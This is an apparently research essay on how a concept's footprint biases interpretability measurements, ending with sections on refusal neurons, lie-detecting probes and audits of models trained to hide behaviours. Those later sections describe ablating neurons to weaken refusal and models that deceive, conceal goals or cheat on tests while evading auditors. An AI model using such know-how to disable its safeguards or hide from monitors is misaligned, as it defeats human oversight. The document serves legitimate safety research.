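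Whether a large footprint makes a concept easier or harder to find depends on the search method. With enough inputs, PCA would find the 10,000-neuron concept first, and an autoencoder would reduce its squared error most by giving that concept a latent. Neither method would favour the four-neuron concept over the hundred-neuron one, because squared error depends on how far a concept moves the activations, not on how many neurons share that movement. Screening would find only the four-neuron concept. It would give its lowest scores to the neurons that carry the 10,000-neuron concept, even though that concept is by far the easiest to read from the layer as a whole.

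## How to compare concepts whose footprints differ

If footprint only distorts the measurement, it is right to adjust for differences in footprint before comparing how much two concepts matter. But footprint can also be one of the reasons a model relies on a concept, and then the adjustment removes part of what the researcher wanted to measure.

### When to adjust for footprint

A concept's frequency in the training data and its difficulty both affect its footprint. The footprint then changes the measured effect, because removing a fixed number of units takes away a smaller share of a concept that uses many units. Frequency may also affect the result directly, if training makes a model rely more on concepts that come up often.

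Suppose a researcher asks whether a model relies more on common concepts than on rare ones. One common concept, like B in the ablation example, has 100 units that each contribute 0.04 to the score. One rare concept, like A, has 4 units that each contribute 1.0, so both concepts contribute 4 in total. A second rare concept has 25 units that each contribute 0.04, for a total of 1.

| Top units removed | Loss for the common concept | Loss for the rare concept with 4 strong units | Loss for the rare concept with 25 weak units |
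|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.16 | 4 | 0.16 |
| 25 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 100 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

When the researcher removes 4 units, the rare concept with strong units again looks 25 times as important as the common one. Dividing each loss by the share of that concept's units removed gives the correct value, 4, for both.

With all the carriers removed, however, the common concept matters four times as much as the weak-unit rare concept. Training gave the common concept more units, so the model really does rely on it more. If the researcher adjusts for footprint by dividing each loss by the number of carriers, both concepts score 0.04 and frequency seems to make no difference.

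In both comparisons, footprint is a mediator, meaning it lies on the path from a cause (frequency) to an outcome (the measured loss). *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) explains that adjusting for a mediator blocks the part of the effect that passes through it. This helps when that part comes from the measurement. When it comes from the model, adjusting does harm unless the researcher wants only the direct effect, which is how much frequency would matter if footprint stayed the same.

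A confounder, by contrast, affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. *The curse of dimensionality*, a study of childhood diarrhoea in Kenya, points out that when one risk factor affects another, each needs its own regression. The same applies to frequency and footprint. To test whether footprint changes the measured effect, a researcher should adjust for frequency, which may affect both. To test whether frequency changes how much the model relies on a concept, the researcher should remove all the carriers and leave footprint out of the regression.

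Adjusting for footprint anyway and treating the result as a lower bound would be a mistake. *Not always towards the null* (Smit, Boroumand and colleagues, 2026) simulated data in which education affects the risk of breast cancer partly through smoking. The correct estimate was that higher education raised the risk by 2 percentage points. Adjusting for smoking increased the estimate to 13 points because it removed the benefit of education reducing smoking. Something similar could happen in a network if common concepts have spare copies that protect them from damage. Frequency would then make the model rely more on a concept while also making the concept harder to damage, and holding footprint fixed would exaggerate the effect of frequency.

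### Matching the size of the change

Size-matched controls equalise the number of units removed, but that number can be a poor guide to how much the activations change. Changing 4 units by 1.0 each moves the activations a distance of 2, and so does changing 100 units by 0.2 each. A norm-matched control instead moves the activations the same distance as the intervention it is compared with.

In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) used such a control on image classifiers that combine attention layers with Mamba layers, which process an image as a sequence. They replaced the output of one block with its average and recorded the resulting change in the activations. They then applied the same change with its channels shuffled. Shuffling keeps the length and location of the change but destroys its connection to what the block computed.

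In the smallest MambaVision model, the real and shuffled changes reduced accuracy by almost the same amount. The average difference across its blocks was between −0.044 and +0.016 percentage points. In DeiT-Small, a classifier that uses only attention, the real change reduced accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled one. Ablation is therefore weak evidence of what any one MambaVision block computes, since an arbitrary change of the same length in the same place reduces accuracy about as much.

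But a block that does little damage can't show a large difference. Removing one block cost the MambaVision models only 0.11 to 0.34 points on average, compared with 1.7 for DeiT-Small and 2.1 for Swin-T, another attention-only classifier. Kousar and Zia therefore also calculated

content share = √(Σ C² / Σ d²)

where d is the damage from removing a block and C is the difference between this damage and that of the shuffled change. (They also subtract an estimate of the noise in C².) By this measure, MambaVision's accuracy results were comparable to Swin-T's, although still far below DeiT-Small's. Small-footprint concepts could raise the same problem, so it makes sense to report both the absolute difference and the share.

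Shuffling can also move a large change into a normally quiet channel, which may do unusual damage. Flipping the sign of the change in randomly chosen channels avoids this, but it leaves the change in about half of all channels exactly as in the real ablation, so it is a weaker test.

Matching by number and matching by norm can fail in different ways, so there is a good case for using both. If the available control latents are individually weaker, no single set can match both, because it takes more of them to produce a change of the same length. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, removed the autoencoder latents that were active both when a model answered a question directly and when it answered after writing out its reasoning. This lowered the probability of the answer much more than removing random latents, whether the random set was matched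 by number or by norm. Removing the same number of latents, chosen only for being the most active, had a slightly larger effect than removing the shared ones.

Dividing an effect by that of a random control can make the result depend on the layer's width. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) compares removing a concept's direction with removing random directions. In a space of d dimensions, the squared overlap between a random direction and any fixed one averages 1/d. The control therefore gets weaker as the layer gets wider, and the ratio can be over five times as large in a layer with 4,096 dimensions as in one with 768, even if removing the concept has the same effect in both. For this reason, the paper does not treat the ratio as an effect size. It relies instead on a direct comparison, in which removing the concept's direction had a larger effect than removing any of the ten random directions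 in every case. That comparison left out cases where removing the concept's direction did not reduce the concept's separation.

### Removing more and more units

A researcher can plot the loss against the number of units removed instead of choosing one budget. In the table of common and rare concepts, as the budget grows, the loss for the common concept rises to match the loss for the strong-unit rare concept, while the gap between it and the loss for the weak-unit one widens. A single budget of 4 units would have given the wrong answer in both comparisons. The height at which each curve levels off shows how much the concept matters, and the number of units needed to reach that height is a measure of its footprint.

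The height of the curve before it levels off also depends on how well the researcher ranks the units. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) plots such curves for a model that predicts mortality, with up to 64 learned concepts as the units. Removing the 26 most important concepts shifted the predicted probability by 0.170, while removing 26 in random order shifted it by 0.099. The curves met at 64 because both orders then included the same concepts.

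Real curves may never level off cleanly, because general damage grows with every unit removed. A curve that continues until the whole layer is gone ends in the same place for every concept. A second curve, made by removing random sets of units, helps show where general damage starts to dominate. If a many-unit concept reaches its full effect only beyond that point, the curve can't separate the concept's own effect from general damage.

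Effects per unit help identify the single point where a small edit or fault would do the most harm. Each unit of the strong-unit rare concept contributes 25 times as much as a unit of the common concept, but this doesn't show which concept the model relies on more. Location can also distort these figures. Kousar and Zia found that MambaVision was several times more sensitive to changes at its attention blocks than to changes of the same relative length at its Mamba blocks. But the attention blocks always come last within a stage, so the difference may be due to their position.

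### Matching and regression across concepts

With enough concepts, a researcher can compare only those with similar footprints or include footprint in a regression. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) matches on a related property, how strongly a latent activates. It pairs latents that respond to a single token with random latents of similar strength at the same positions. Removing the single-token latents did more damage across 2,626 pairs from one set of autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B and 4,574 from another. The difference held even among the weakest quarter, so strength alone doesn't explain it. But it was clearer among stronger latents, so the average depends on which strengths the sample contains. A comparison of two kinds of concept should therefore show the result at several strengths or footprints instead of a single adjusted figure.

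Matching can also create false differences. Cinelli and colleagues give the example of babies with low birth weight, who had lower mortality if their mothers smoked, although smoking is associated with higher mortality overall. A likely reason is that when a non-smoker's baby is very small, something else is often wrong, such as malnutrition or a birth defect. Similarly, a rare concept with as large a footprint as a common one probably has some other property that enlarges its footprint, such as being unusually useful for prediction. Comparing the two at equal footprint would then make rare concepts in general look more important than they are.

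Regression is also limited because footprint is hard to measure. If the distortion depends on the share of a concept's carriers that the researcher removes, adjusting for a noisy count of those carriers will correct only part of the distortion.

Studies of brain damage face a similar problem. Researchers look for places where damage is associated with a particular deficit, but large lesions damage many places and tend to cause more deficits, so many studies adjust for lesion volume. Sperber, Gallucci and colleagues (2026), in *How covariate control can bias our insights into brain architecture and pathology*, tested this adjustment using real lesions from 183 stroke patients and simulated deficits that depended only on whether the lesion touched a chosen region. Adjusting for volume cut the median number of significant locations from 584 to 11. A large lesion is more likely to touch any given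 region, so the adjustment removed much of the real effect along with the bias it was meant to correct. Sperber and colleagues recommend reporting results both with and without the adjustment.

*Methodological Choices Strongly Modulate the Sensitivity and Specificity of Lesion‐Symptom Mapping Analyses* (Moore, Rorden and colleagues, 2026) found that a milder correction did better in simulations. This correction divides each damaged location's score by the square root of the lesion's volume. A lesion covering 100 locations gets 0.1 at each, and one covering 10,000 gets 0.01, so every lesion becomes a vector of length 1, much as in a norm-matched comparison. Among analyses that found anything, this correction recovered 49% of the target region on average, compared with 44% for regression and 42% for no correction. But fewer of its analyses found anything, and 94% of the locations it identified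 were still outside the target. The average for no correction also includes a less accurate statistical test that the researchers could not combine with a correction, so the benefit over no correction may be smaller than it looks.

Lesion volume is more like the number of units a researcher removes from a network than like a concept's footprint. The researcher can choose that number, whereas the extent of a stroke's damage depends on the brain's blood supply.

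### Planting a concept

The lesion simulations were informative because the researchers knew the right answer. Researchers can do the same with networks by planting a concept and varying its footprint while keeping its role the same.

A researcher can enlarge a concept's footprint without retraining the network by replacing one neuron with 100 copies, each with the same incoming weights and a hundredth of the outgoing weights. The network still gives the same output for every input, but 100 units now carry what one unit carried before. Any change in an interpretability result must therefore come from the method.

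If the output responds linearly, we can calculate how each result should change. Removing one copy has 1% of the effect of removing the original neuron, and each copy's slope-based attribution score is 1% of the original neuron's. A steering vector of fixed length has 10% of its original effect, because spreading the same length over 100 copies changes each by a tenth as much, and the output is a hundredth as sensitive to each copy. Removing all the copies has the same effect as removing the original neuron, and steering with the full mean difference has the same effect as before.

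This test isolates the measurement problem, but exact copies are unusually simple many-unit concepts. Each copy responds as strongly as the original neuron, so the copies are easy to find if the original was. A concept made of many weak, noisy responses is harder to plant. The training-order experiments by Lampinen and colleagues come closer to this case, because they changed the footprints of the same two concepts through training. However, the order of training may also change how the network computes a concept. Neither design can show how common such concepts are in a large language model.

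### Overlap between sets of different sizes

Researchers also compare concepts by asking whether the same units carry them. A common measure is the Jaccard index:

Jaccard index = number of units in both sets / number of units in at least one set

It works badly when the sets differ in size. The table shows its results for sets drawn from OpenCoder's 147,456 neurons, where Wilam's carrier sets contain 7,373 neurons each.

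| Sizes of the two sets | Shared by chance | Jaccard index by chance | Highest possible Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,373 and 7,373 | 369 | 0.026 | 1 |
| 100 and 7,373 | 5 | 0.0007 | 0.014 |
| 100 and 100 | 0.07 | 0.0003 | 1 |

If all 100 units that carry one concept are also among the 7,373 that carry another, the Jaccard index for the pair is only 0.014. Two unrelated sets of 7,373 units score almost twice as high. Ranking pairs of concepts by this index would therefore place a pair in which one set contains the other below a pair that overlaps only by chance.

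Dividing the number of shared units by the size of the smaller set fixes the maximum at 1, but the value expected by chance still depends on the size of the larger set. A better measure is

corrected overlap = (shared − expected by chance) / (most possible − expected by chance)

If the sets of 100 and 7,373 share 50 neurons, the corrected overlap is (50 − 5) / (100 − 5), or 0.47.

In practice, two measurements of the same concept don't fully agree, so even this wrongly assumes that a perfect match is possible. Wilam compared the carriers of the "for" loop with those of the "for" in a comprehension, Python's shorthand for building a list. The two sets shared 25% to 27% of their neurons, while chance would give 5% and measuring the loop twice gave 87%. The overlap is therefore about a quarter of the way from chance to the maximum one could expect. That maximum will usually be lower for a concept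 with a weak, diffuse response, because small errors can change which of its many similar units are selected.

Using sets of the same size for every concept makes their overlaps easier to compare but hides differences in footprint. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) examined 67 grammatical phenomena in seven language models. For each phenomenon, they selected the 1% of residual-stream units that best distinguished grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, which is 768 units in the largest version of GPT-2. Phenomena from different types of agreement, such as subjects with verbs and determiners with nouns, shared 15% to 23% of their units on average. Agreement phenomena shared only 6% to 8% with other kinds of grammatical phenomena, compared with the 1% expected by chance.

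A fixed cut-off could make such figures too low. Suppose two phenomena depend equally on the same 5,000 units. If noise decides which 768 of them each set contains, the sets will overlap by only 15%. Two measurements of one phenomenon would then also overlap by only 15%, but Kryvosheieva and colleagues found overlaps of 63% to 95% between measurements from two halves of the sentences. Noise of this kind therefore can't explain most of their results. This split-half check can't rule out that a phenomenon has a stable top 1% of units and many others that contribute more weakly, and the researchers acknowledge that their method may overlook more distributed representations.

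This matters more for their ablations. Removing the top 1% of units lowered accuracy by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for random units, but the average drop ranged from 0.8 points in DeepSeek's model to 20.9 in Gemma. Gemma's drop may be larger simply because its top 1% contains more of what it uses. Removing the selected units also lowered accuracy more than removing random units at cut-offs of 0.5% and 5%, which supports the claim that the selected units matter.

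### When the ranking method changes the answer

Even with the same budget for every concept, the method of ranking units can change the result. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* tests this with neurons selective for Chinese or English in 17 language models. The researchers removed the top-ranked fraction of neurons for one language and measured whether this hurt the model's performance in that language more than in the other.

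The way neurons are ranked can change whether Chinese appears to have its own neurons while English mostly does not. When neurons were ranked by gradient times activation, removing the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models, but removing the English neurons hurt English significantly more than Chinese in only 5. When they were ranked by the difference in activation between the languages, removing each language's neurons hurt that language significantly more in 7 of the 9 models reported. The paper calls this a reversal, although the equal counts suggest that the difference between the languages disappeared. Under the first ranking, when both ablations are taken together, removing a language's neurons hurt that language more than the other in every model.

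Footprint could explain the weak English result. If English is spread over more neurons, the same top fraction contains less of it, and if many of those neurons duplicate one another, ranking by activation would find them more easily than ranking by slope. The paper's simpler explanation is that a neuron can respond strongly to a language without affecting the output much. Plotting the English effect against the fraction of neurons removed could help decide between the two explanations. The paper reports that the Chinese effect is stable as this fraction changes. If English is a many-unit concept, its effect should keep growing well after the Chinese effect has levelled off.

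## Whether safety-relevant concepts are missed more often

The simple argument that interpretability methods miss safety-relevant concepts more often than other concepts has two premises, both doubtful as general claims. The first is that safety-relevant concepts have small footprints, and the second is that the methods tend to miss concepts with small footprints. "Small" may also mean something different in each premise.

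### How many neurons refusal depends on

Most of the evidence for the first premise concerns refusal. Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, measured how strongly Qwen3-4B, a small language model from Alibaba, favours refusal words over agreement words at the start of its response. They ranked the model's 350,208 neurons by their estimated contribution to this preference. Removing the top 50, or 0.014%, reduced the preference by 57% on 200 harmful requests not used in the ranking. Removing 50 random neurons barely changed it.

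The effect kept growing with more neurons, to 64% with 100 and 71% with 200, so the 50 are not the whole representation. They also seem to control something narrower than refusal. On another 520 harmful requests, removing them changed the form of the response in 80% of cases, most often from a stock refusal to a warning that the activity was illegal or unethical. Only three responses gave harmful help, all with disclaimers, and the warnings survived the removal of 500 neurons. Liu and colleagues conclude that the 50 neurons control how the model words a refusal, and that the reluctance behind it is spread over parts of the network that their method can't see. (A smaller test in the same paper is hard to square with this, since it counted 12 of 14 responses as switching from refusal to compliance. It used only the first 60 tokens of each response, which may be too few to tell a warning from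 help.)

In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied ten models that take both text and images. In each model they found 48 to 130 neurons, roughly 0.01% of the total, that contribute to refusing harmful text. Without these neurons, refusals in a broad test of harmful requests fell by 43 percentage points on average, ranging from 8 to 87 points across models. In some models the neurons again mainly affected stock phrases. In one, actual refusals fell only 9% as much as responses containing those phrases.

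The evidence is also mixed when researchers count directions instead of neurons. Coalson and Hong (2026) point out in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* that refusal involves several directions, yet disabling one of them is often enough to make refusal fail. A concept's representation can therefore be larger than the part of it that a behaviour depends on.

### How selection rules affect the count

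Some of these small numbers come from the researchers' own rules. *Tripwire* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence that makes a model refuse by holding certain neurons at the values they usually have on harmful requests. Almost every neuron responded differently to 200 harmful prompts than to 200 harmless ones. There was no natural cutoff, so the researchers filtered the neurons, ranked the rest, and kept the top 1,000 or 2,500.

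In Qwen2.5-7B, 2,500 neurons are about 0.24% of the total. An older method, which selects neurons by their weights in a probe, selected 9,664 in the same model, or 15,808 with a slightly looser threshold. The 0.24% therefore reflects how many neurons the researchers chose to select, not how much of the model represents harm. "Almost every neuron" is probably too high, though, because the harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections and may also have differed in topic and style.

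In the defence, a small set of neurons was enough to trigger refusal. With 1,000 neurons held in place, the average success rate of four attacks on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 24% to about 5%, and with 2,500 it fell to about 2%. But as with steering through a few neurons, the other neurons may still play a part when the model recognises harm on its own.

Li and colleagues did not fix the final number of neurons in advance. In each round of their search, they used a probe to narrow about a million neurons to 500 candidates. They measured each candidate's effect on refusal and kept only those whose effects stood out from the effects of 300 control neurons, with a correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5%. Because self-repair can hide backup neurons, they switched off the neurons they had found and searched again, for three rounds in all.

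The first round found only 38% to 78% of the final set, so a single search would have seriously undercounted. Even three rounds may not have been enough, because in Gemma 4 31B they found 64, 29 and 30 neurons, and the number did not fall between the second and third.

Like neuron screening, this search favours concepts represented by few neurons, because each neuron has to stand out on its own. If an effect is spread across enough neurons, few or none of them will stand out.

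### A concept with almost no neurons and many directions

Li and colleagues may have missed a safety-relevant concept when they looked for neurons that respond to harmful images. They paired each image with the same neutral question, so that only the image could reveal the harm, and found between 0 and 9 neurons per model. They found none in Gemma 4 31B, even though it refused more than 90% of the harmful images. The few neurons found in other models mattered for images like those used in the search but had little consistent effect on new ones.

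Judging by the number of neurons, models' representation of harm is far smaller for images than for text. Li and colleagues argue the opposite, based on removing directions instead. For text, removing more than five directions hardly increased the effect on refusal, whereas for images the effect kept growing up to 50. They conclude that models represent harm in images diffusely.

The evidence for this is suggestive but not strong. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, going from 5 to 50 directions reduced refusals of harmful images by a further 20 percentage points, but 14 of those points also appeared with random directions. The representation of harm in images may also not be fully separate from that of harm in text, since removing the neurons for harmful text reduced refusals of harmful images by about 20 points on average. Still, the Gemma result shows that a search can fail to find any neurons for a behaviour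 that the model displays almost every time. A very low count can mean that the concept's representation is tiny, or that it is too spread out for the search to detect.

### Deception, hidden goals and awareness of being tested

Refusal is unusual among safety-relevant concepts because developers train models to refuse and can supply as many examples as they like. Deception, hidden goals and awareness of being tested may be rarer, more complex or both. To deceive someone, a model may have to combine what is true, what the listener believes and what the listener is meant to believe. If large models behave like the small networks that Lampinen and colleagues trained, such a complex concept would explain less variance than a simple one. Awareness of being tested might come up rarely in ordinary text but often in safety tests, and its share of the variance would then depend heavily on the data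 used to measure it.

These are guesses about footprint, and the little evidence on deception suggests the opposite. In an experiment in *Rift* (2026), two models chose to lie about facts they knew. The researchers measured the rank of the activations, roughly the number of dimensions they occupy. Every lie had a higher rank than a truthful answer about the same fact, and rank rose further when the models were also told to hide the deception. *Rift* notes that those instructions made the prompt longer, which can itself increase rank. Rank also reflects all of the activity during a lie, including inventing a false answer, rather than just the concept of deceiving.

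It's also unclear whether deception is one concept. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) says a detector's job would be easiest if the model had a single "deception" feature that was active whenever it lied or deceived. If lying to protect a secret and lying to please a user involve different features, it makes little sense to ask how large the representation of deception in general is. A method could then find one kind of deception easily and miss another.

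### Which kinds of smallness lead to misses

The second premise depends on what makes a concept small and how the researcher searches for it. The earlier results on PCA, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and neuron screening suggest the following pattern:

| How the model represents the concept | Methods likely to miss it | Methods more likely to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong responses in a few neurons | None for that reason alone | Neuron screening, ablation with a small budget |
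| Little variance | PCA, similarity analysis, SAEs | A probe trained on labelled examples |
| Rarely present in ordinary text | SAEs trained on ordinary text | A probe trained on equal numbers of examples with and without the concept |
| Weak responses in many neurons | Neuron screening, ablation with a small budget | A probe trained on the whole layer |

The evidence that refusal has a small footprint is that a few neurons have a large effect on it, but neuron-level methods find such concepts most easily. Methods tend to miss concepts that are small in other ways, because they explain little variance or are rare. The refusal studies don't show that refusal is small in either of those ways, which weakens the argument that safety-relevant concepts are missed more often.

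A weaker version of the argument still holds. Probes are the best remedy for most of the problems in the table, but they need labelled examples. An auditor can easily collect examples of harmful requests, but not of a hidden goal that nobody has thought of. To find such a goal, the auditor may have to rely on an SAE or another method that doesn't need labels, and these methods are the most likely to miss rare or low-variance concepts.

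### Finding harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a direct comparison of SAEs with probes. The task was to detect harmful intent in a user's prompt, including when the user tried to disguise it. They trained on about 4,000 prompts to Gemma 2 9B and tested on another 3,850 from different sources. The test prompts included new kinds of disguise and harmless requests that mentioned harmful text, such as a request for synonyms of its key words.

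A linear probe on all the activations was nearly perfect, even on the new kinds of prompt. A probe on a single SAE latent couldn't fit the training examples. With about 20 latents, the probe fitted those examples and worked on similar ones, but did distinctly worse on the new kinds. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained an ordinary probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. This probe too did significantly worse on new kinds of prompt than a probe on the original activations. The SAE had therefore discarded relevant information, so the number of latents the concept needed did not fully explain the problem.

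This is a clear case of a popular method missing much of a safety-relevant concept that is easy to read from the layer as a whole. But it doesn't show that harmful intent has a small footprint. Smith and colleagues suggest that the SAE may have failed to learn the concept, or that the model may have no basic concept of harmful intent and the probe combined many other concepts. They also cite disappointing results for SAEs in other work on probing, unlearning and steering, so the weakness may not be specific to safety. They note that the few successes often involve simple concepts, such as whether a text is a regular expression (a pattern for searching text), so if harmful intent is harder for SAEs than an ordinary concept, its complexity could be the reason.

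### Detecting lies

The choice between SAEs and ordinary activations mattered much less for deception. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (*Beyond Liars' Bench*, 2026) trained probes on 1,000 examples from a data set of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, then tested them on four other kinds of lie. For comparison, they trained and tested separate probes on each kind of lie. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 27B. Each score is the probability that the probe rates a random lie as more deceptive than a random honest answer, so guessing gives 0.5.

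| Kind of lie in the test | Trained on other lies: activations | Trained on other lies: SAE latents | Trained on the same kind: activations | Trained on the same kind: SAE latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims about itself, such as being human | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Denying knowledge of a secret | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Wrong answers in a harmful context | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
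| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

Probes trained on the right kind of lie did fairly well, and the SAE lost almost none of the information they needed. Probes trained on other lies mostly did no better than guessing. In another model, Mistral Small 3.1 24B, these probes scored as low as 0.12 when the model denied having hazardous knowledge, so they usually rated the lies as more honest than the honest answers.

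This pattern fits a failure to generalise between kinds of lie better than a small representation. If the signal were too weak to detect, the probes trained on the same kind of lie should have failed too. But those probes also had the advantage of reading the activations after the researchers had asked the model whether its last response was deceptive. They may also have learned something specific to each data set rather than deception.

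Moustafa and colleagues also removed the directions found by a series of probes, but this did not uniformly destroy the signal. They take this as a sign that deception is partly distributed. But the result of repeated erasure depends on the coordinates, so it is weak evidence about footprint.

Labels may not help anyone find the SAE latents that respond when a model lies, even if such latents exist. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) set up a game in which lying helped models achieve their goals. Latents automatically labelled as related to deception were rarely active when the models lied, and steering with more than 100 of them didn't stop the lies. The researchers still found useful structure in the activations without relying on labels. Perhaps the labelled latents respond to text about deception, such as a story with a liar in it, and not to the model's own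 lies. DeLeeuw and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary.

### Finding planted behaviours

Researchers can test audits more directly by training a model to have a hidden behaviour and checking whether an auditor finds it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this in *AuditBench* with 14 behaviours, including excessive deference to users, secret loyalty to a country and opposition to AI regulation. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one behaviour and not to confess it. Another AI model then investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools, ending each investigation with ten guesses about the behaviour.

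The investigator found the behaviour 35.5% of the time using only ordinary conversation. The best tool, which had another model write many openings for the target to continue, raised the success rate to 58% without needing access to the target's activations. SAEs gave little benefit overall, and steering towards honesty lowered the rate to 22.3%, partly because the steered models reported problems they didn't have.

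SAEs helped a lot in a few cases. For one version that opposed AI regulation, success rose from 1 in 16 investigations to 8 in 16, because the latents pointed the investigator towards AI policy. Another model had learned to cheat on programming problems by writing code that only passed the tests. The SAE brought up latents related to programming contests, but the investigator still asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. The success rate can therefore be low even when the method picks up the relevant concepts, because the investigator may not use them.

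The training method the researchers used to plant a behaviour strongly affected how easy it was to find. For the same 14 behaviours, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% with the easiest method and 22.2% with the hardest. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and Fornasiere (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, report similar variation across 61 smaller models trained with seven techniques. Much of this variation remained after they accounted for how strongly each model showed its behaviour. More realistic training often made the behaviour harder to find, so audits of planted behaviours may make interpretability methods look better than they are.

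Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that the training used to plant behaviours had damaged some models' general abilities, and that the logit lens tended to work better on the less damaged models. Across 19 models from the *Lottery* study, its success correlated with general knowledge at 0.76. Such damage could make a method look worse than it would on a realistic model, which is the opposite of the bias that Szablewski and colleagues describe. The behaviours in those 19 models were also harmless quirks, so a behaviour can be hard to find for reasons unrelated to safety.

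None of these audits measured how large the planted behaviours' representations were. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training changes a small, easily interpreted part of a model's representations, whereas a behaviour that emerges on its own may be more diffuse. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether tools that help with planted behaviours also help with naturally occurring ones.

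### Comparing safety-relevant and ordinary concepts

Failures to find deception or hidden goals do not show that safety-relevant concepts are missed more often, because the same methods might miss ordinary concepts just as often. Liu and colleagues come closest to comparing the two. They searched Qwen3-4B for the neurons behind eight behaviours and removed the top 50 for each. This reduced the model's preference for refusing by 64% on the requests used in the search, and the corresponding measure of sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) by 80%. Removing the neurons for the six ordinary behaviours, including language choice, factual recall and arithmetic, had no effect. Even removing 200 neurons for language choice never made the model switch to Chinese.

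In this test, the method found the safety-relevant behaviours and missed the ordinary ones. Liu and colleagues think this is because developers train models to refuse requests and correct users after earlier training has taught them to go along with whatever they read. The later training appears to counter this tendency mainly through a few neurons, whereas the ordinary behaviours depend more on attention. Even if this explanation is right, it gives no reason to expect that a hidden goal developers never meant to create would also be concentrated in a few neurons. The explanation also doesn't hold for refusal in Gemma 2 9B, where removing the neurons identified for refusal had no effect, however many the researchers removed.

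The comparison also does not control for footprint. The top 50 neurons may include much of what the model uses to word a refusal but only a tiny part of what it uses for arithmetic. None of these studies compares detection rates for safety-relevant and ordinary concepts with similar footprints.

Footprint is a mediator in this argument, so a comparison matched by footprint would not be enough by itself. A researcher should first compare the two groups without matching, to see whether a method misses more of the safety-relevant concepts. If it does, matching them by footprint would show whether footprint explains the gap. Any remaining gap would need another explanation, such as the difficulty of collecting realistic examples of a model hiding a goal.
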